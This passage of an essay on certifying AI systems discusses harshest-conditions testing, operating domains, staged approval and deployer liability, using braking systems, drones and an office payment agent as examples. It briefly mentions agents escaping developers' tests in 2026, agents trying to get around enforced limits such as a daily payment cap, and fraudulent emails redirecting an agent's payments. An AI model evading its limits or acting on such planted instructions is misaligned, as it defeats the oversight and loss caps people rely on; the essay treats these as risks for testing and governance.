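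A more serious objection was that rods are far simpler than language models. A short description covers almost everything a rod does, whereas a model can cause many kinds of harm in response to many kinds of input. The commenter thought that testers who try to provoke harm, and recognise it when they see it, might do better than a written definition. The testing group ARC tried and failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do dangerous things, which was some evidence that doing so was hard. Manheim answered that cars are complex too and still have detailed standards. But engineers know what cars are for, as the commenter had noted, while developers often release language models before anyone knows their main uses. Manheim accepted that even a vague description of harm would be better than none.

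The commenter also feared that developers would learn to satisfy the standard without making their models safer. Carmakers did something similar when they tuned their cars to Euro NCAP's fixed test points. Keeping parts of the testing secret can help prevent this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, suggests that the regulator hide which of a developer's experiments it will repeat and build up its own private tests.

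Another participant called standards for AI both impossible and unnecessary, because industries with standards have still drifted into disasters. Manheim correctly replied that this shows only that standards are not sufficient. The critic then conceded that standards reduce accidents in the way checklists do, and proposed the name "AI safety baseline standard" so that companies could not present compliance as proof of safety.

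### The case against the rule

Opponents can object that "harshest" has no clear meaning for software, because engineers often don't know which conditions are worse. Some conditions are clearly worse, such as longer running time for the Patriot's clock. A standard can also leave the applicant to work out which conditions are worst for its own equipment. For example, *Certified Safe* quotes a US aviation rule that requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes "at the critical ambient conditions" after an emergency landing.

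An AI standard could similarly require the developer to search a stated range of conditions for those in which its system performs worst, and require an independent tester to repeat the search. Both searches could still miss the worst conditions.

A second objection is that designers will optimise for the extreme test at the expense of ordinary performance. Networks trained to be provably robust to larger pixel changes already label fewer ordinary photographs correctly. Similarly, a carmaker might tune its braking software to pass a severe fog test and make it less reliable in clear weather.

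| | Misses in clear weather | Misses in fog | Overall, if 1% of encounters are in fog | Overall, if 10% are in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Version B | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 2,600 |

Version B is five times as good in fog, but where fog is rare it misses about twice as many pedestrians overall. It is the better choice only when fog accounts for more than about 2.3% of encounters. A regulator that tested only in fog would approve version B everywhere. Separate limits for clear weather and fog would prevent this, but the regulator would have to check that some affordable product could meet both.

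The rule could also keep out systems that are safer than what they replace. Suppose drivers in some country hit 1,000 pedestrians a year, 50 of them in fog. If every car had a new braking system, it could prevent 40% of the collisions in clear weather and none in fog, or 380 a year. A strict rule delays the system by two years, but the delayed version also prevents 40% of the collisions in fog. The delay allows 760 collisions that the system could have prevented, and the improvement prevents 20 more a year, so it would take 38 years to make up for the delay.

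That calculation assumes a driver is still watching the road. If the braking system does nothing in fog, the driver is no worse off than without it, unless the system has made the driver less careful. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has no driver to brake instead. The case for severe tests is therefore much stronger for systems that replace an existing safeguard than for those that add a new one.

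*Certified Safe* acknowledges that approval may be too expensive for small or new firms, but it considers this problem solvable and mentions subsidies as a remedy. Some of the money spent on approval may also be wasted, as when the military paid to seal Arctic radios against tropical humidity.

The objection about general-purpose models is the hardest to answer. In the discussion of Manheim's post, one participant said that a safe building is one that doesn't collapse, while a safe language model has to avoid every type of harm. Manheim replied that building rules cover much more than collapse, from radon gas to fire exits. The list can grow as people discover new hazards. But a building stays in one place and has a known use, whereas the same model can write poems and approve loans. "The harshest foreseeable conditions" therefore has no definite meaning for a bare general-purpose model,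 and a certifier needs either a particular application or limits that the model cannot exceed.

### Positions between the extremes

One option is to certify an AI system only for a declared domain, like the rating on Manheim's rod, but with enforced limits that stop people from using it outside that domain. Enforcement is easier for a robotaxi company, which can keep its cars in the depot during a storm, than for a carmaker, which cannot keep its customers from driving in fog. Waymo's trouble with floods shows that the enforcement also needs severe tests.

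Limits are even harder to enforce on a capable agent. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that advanced AI may be hard to confine to a domain because it can exploit weaknesses in software or manipulate people. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 make that concern more concrete. Korzekwa still thinks product-safety rules could be useful alongside other measures. For agents, testers would have to assume the system may try to get around its limits.

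Certification could require safe failure in all conditions but full performance only inside the operating domain. The braking system would have to stop for pedestrians when visibility is at least, say, 150 metres, and warn the driver in time when it is lower. Tests outside the domain would check the warning instead of the brakes, in thin haze as well as dense fog.

An action meant to be safe can be dangerous in some places. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. The drone rarely loses its connection in a suburb, but in a city, concrete buildings block the signal more often, and the drone may land on a delivery robot. One solution is for it to land on roofs. A certifier who approved the emergency landing in the suburb would have learned little about its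 safety in the city.

Industrial standards such as IEC 61508 require more evidence where a failure could do more damage. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), the engineer Jeffrey Snover applies the same idea to AI. An app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is safe regardless of the model inside it, but the same model would need far more scrutiny in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check it.

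This approach directs money to where it matters, but a rating for each use can overlook how many copies of a model are running. One wrong dose of a mild painkiller is a small harm, but if 10,000 pharmacies run the same model and it makes the same mistake in all of them, the total harm may be large.

**Staged approval.** In dynamic certification, the certifier first allows a few uses in a few settings, then expands or restricts them as evidence arrives. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that may at first fly only over rural areas in daylight. If it performs well, the certifier can let it fly at night or over towns, and can withdraw permission if its performance gets worse.

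A system's success at flying in daylight is weak evidence that it can fly at night. The 2022 proposal therefore includes a stage between the laboratory and ordinary use. Testers take the system to a controlled place, such as an industrial park with little traffic, and put it in hard situations to find where it stops working properly. The system enters real use only after this stage, at first under close supervision.

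The proposal compares this to how the FDA approves drugs for narrow uses first, but says the FDA's procedures cannot carry over directly. One important difference is that patients consent to join a drug trial, while people under a drone's flight path usually have no say.

According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), when the context changes, only the parameters that changed need new tests, along with checks that earlier results still hold. This saves a lot of work, but it is risky for a learned model if two conditions interact, as rain and darkness can.

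*Certified Safe* proposes deployment categories with special conditions, an idea it borrows from aviation. Different types of aircraft have different basic requirements, and the regulator adds special conditions for unusual features (the Airbus A380 had 32). An AI model's basic requirements would similarly depend on where its developer plans to deploy it. A model for a laboratory's own trusted staff, for example, might need fewer tests for bias than a public one. If training produced a model that could browse the internet on its own, the regulator could add a condition that it obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

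This is a harshest-conditions rule with a limit, because the tests would try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using only methods available in the planned setting. For the braking system, the category might be driver assistance on public roads, and a car that relies only on cameras might have to meet a special condition about haze.

Regulators still have to write the requirements for each category. *Certified Safe* calls it a major unsolved problem to write a complete list and show that a system meets each item, and warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety. Requirements also give developers a reason to narrow the approved setting, because a developer whose model fails one can drop the use that caused the failure instead of changing the model and repeating many tests. Dropping a dangerous use is often a good result, provided that someone enforces the restriction.

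A fixed code can also become too rigid. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises proposals to turn safety cases for advanced AI into hard standards. It treats a safety case as an argument about one application in one environment, and expects the developer to keep that argument up to date from design to retirement. It also warns of "paper safety", where the argument becomes a document that people merely sign. A special condition with a measurable result would be harder to sign off without doing the work.

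### An office agent with email and payments

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and bank account to answer suppliers and pay invoices. The full harshest-conditions rule is of little use here because a fraudster can always write a more convincing email, so there is no worst possible email to test.

Testing the model alone isn't enough either. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, notes that attackers can hijack an agent's goals or abuse its privileges only after someone has given it real permissions. *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety* points out that when agents manage workflows, the parts can all work correctly and still cause harm together. For example, a criminal might take over a supplier's email account and send new bank details. The agent reads the message correctly, a manager sees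 a familiar name and approves the payment, and the payment tool sends the money to the criminal's account as instructed.

Software limits are more effective for this agent than for the braking system. The table combines enforced limits with strictness that increases with harm. The amounts are invented.

| Action | Enforced limit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | The agent cannot send it | Ordinary accuracy tests |
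| Email colleagues | Internal addresses only | Tests with hurried and ambiguous requests |
| Pay a known supplier | €500 per payment, €2,000 a day | Tests with forged invoices, hidden instructions and faulty tools |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A person phones the supplier first | Tests of whether staff really make the call |

The limits let certifiers estimate the most money the company could lose without having to identify the worst possible email, which is impossible. At €2,000 a day, the total depends on how soon someone notices. If the company checks its accounts once a month, it could lose about €60,000. Testers can try to break the limits directly, and it is worth doing so under the harshest conditions, including with an agent that tries to get around the daily cap.

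Safe failure also has to be tested. If the agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Testers would have to interrupt it at every step and check what happens next.

Staged approval suits the agent fairly well, because the company can start with drafts and add payments later. But after 3,000 correct payments under a €500 cap, the company should not assume that the error rate will stay the same under a €50,000 cap. A higher cap makes the agent a more attractive target, so raising the cap after good performance exposes the agent to harsher conditions.

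### Certifying the model or the application

Snover argues that only systems can be safe or unsafe, and that AI is a component. A hard disk may be a poor place for a hospital's only copy of its records, but it works well as one of several in different cities. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about misuse. A model that writes a marketing email has no information about whether the link in it leads to a fraudulent website, so it cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They make an exception for a few outputs harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material.

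O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, answers that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Practical reasons support this view. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying models rather than applications, and lists as one advantage that only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models. If 5,000 applications used the same model, testing the model once for a common weakness would be much cheaper than testing every application for it.

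Some harms also occur before there is any application to certify, as Korzekwa warned in 2023 and as later happened with the escaped agents. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval before training begins, which could address this risk.

A certificate for an application can state that the office agent is safe with these tools and limits. An approval for a model can cover how its developer trains and contains it, and can include information for application builders on how often it fails and under which conditions. Snover complains that engineers now receive vague categories of concern instead of measured failure rates. Any change to the model would also require a review of the applications that depend on it.

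### Responsibility for use outside the domain

A certificate for a limited domain raises the question of who must show that the system is safe when a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, uses it outside that domain. Snover sees both sides avoiding this work, with some people trying to build a certified safe model and hand it over, and engineers waiting for that certificate before they proceed.

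The cybersecurity essay argues that deployers should bear much of the responsibility, because only they can see how a system behaves in their own organisation. It cites 2011 guidance from US bank regulators that made each bank responsible for the risks of the models it used, including those built by vendors. A small bank could do less checking than a large one, but it still had to do some. Similarly, under European law, a deployer that puts a system to a new high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider.

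Many deployers may not be ready for this. The essay reports that 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% describe their governance of those agents as well defined and adequately resourced. Deployers also usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they depend on the developer to tell them the model's weaknesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to a legal principle that could divide the burden by making the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply responsible for it. A carmaker can build in a visibility warning much more easily than a driver can learn the camera's limits, so the burden for fog should fall on the carmaker. If a delivery company covers the camera with its logo after reading a clear warning, the burden moves to the delivery company. A company that raises the office agent's payment cap from €500 to €50,000 should have to run new tests first. But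 the developer should share the losses if it advertised the agent for large payments, or let anyone raise the cap with one click and no warning.

*Certified Safe* is stricter and would make any deployment not listed on a model's approval card illegal. The rule is clear, but *Certified Safe* describes unapproved deployment as one of the hardest violations to prevent, partly because a company could secretly use a model in its own offices. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory testing and certification of robots. They also want clearer liability, because it may be hard to decide whom to blame when, for example, a surgical robot removes a healthy organ.

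A system can be unprepared for new conditions even when it is clear who is responsible for it. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings gives the example of Cruise, which expanded its self-driving service to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. Cruise both developed and operated the cars, so there was no other company to blame.
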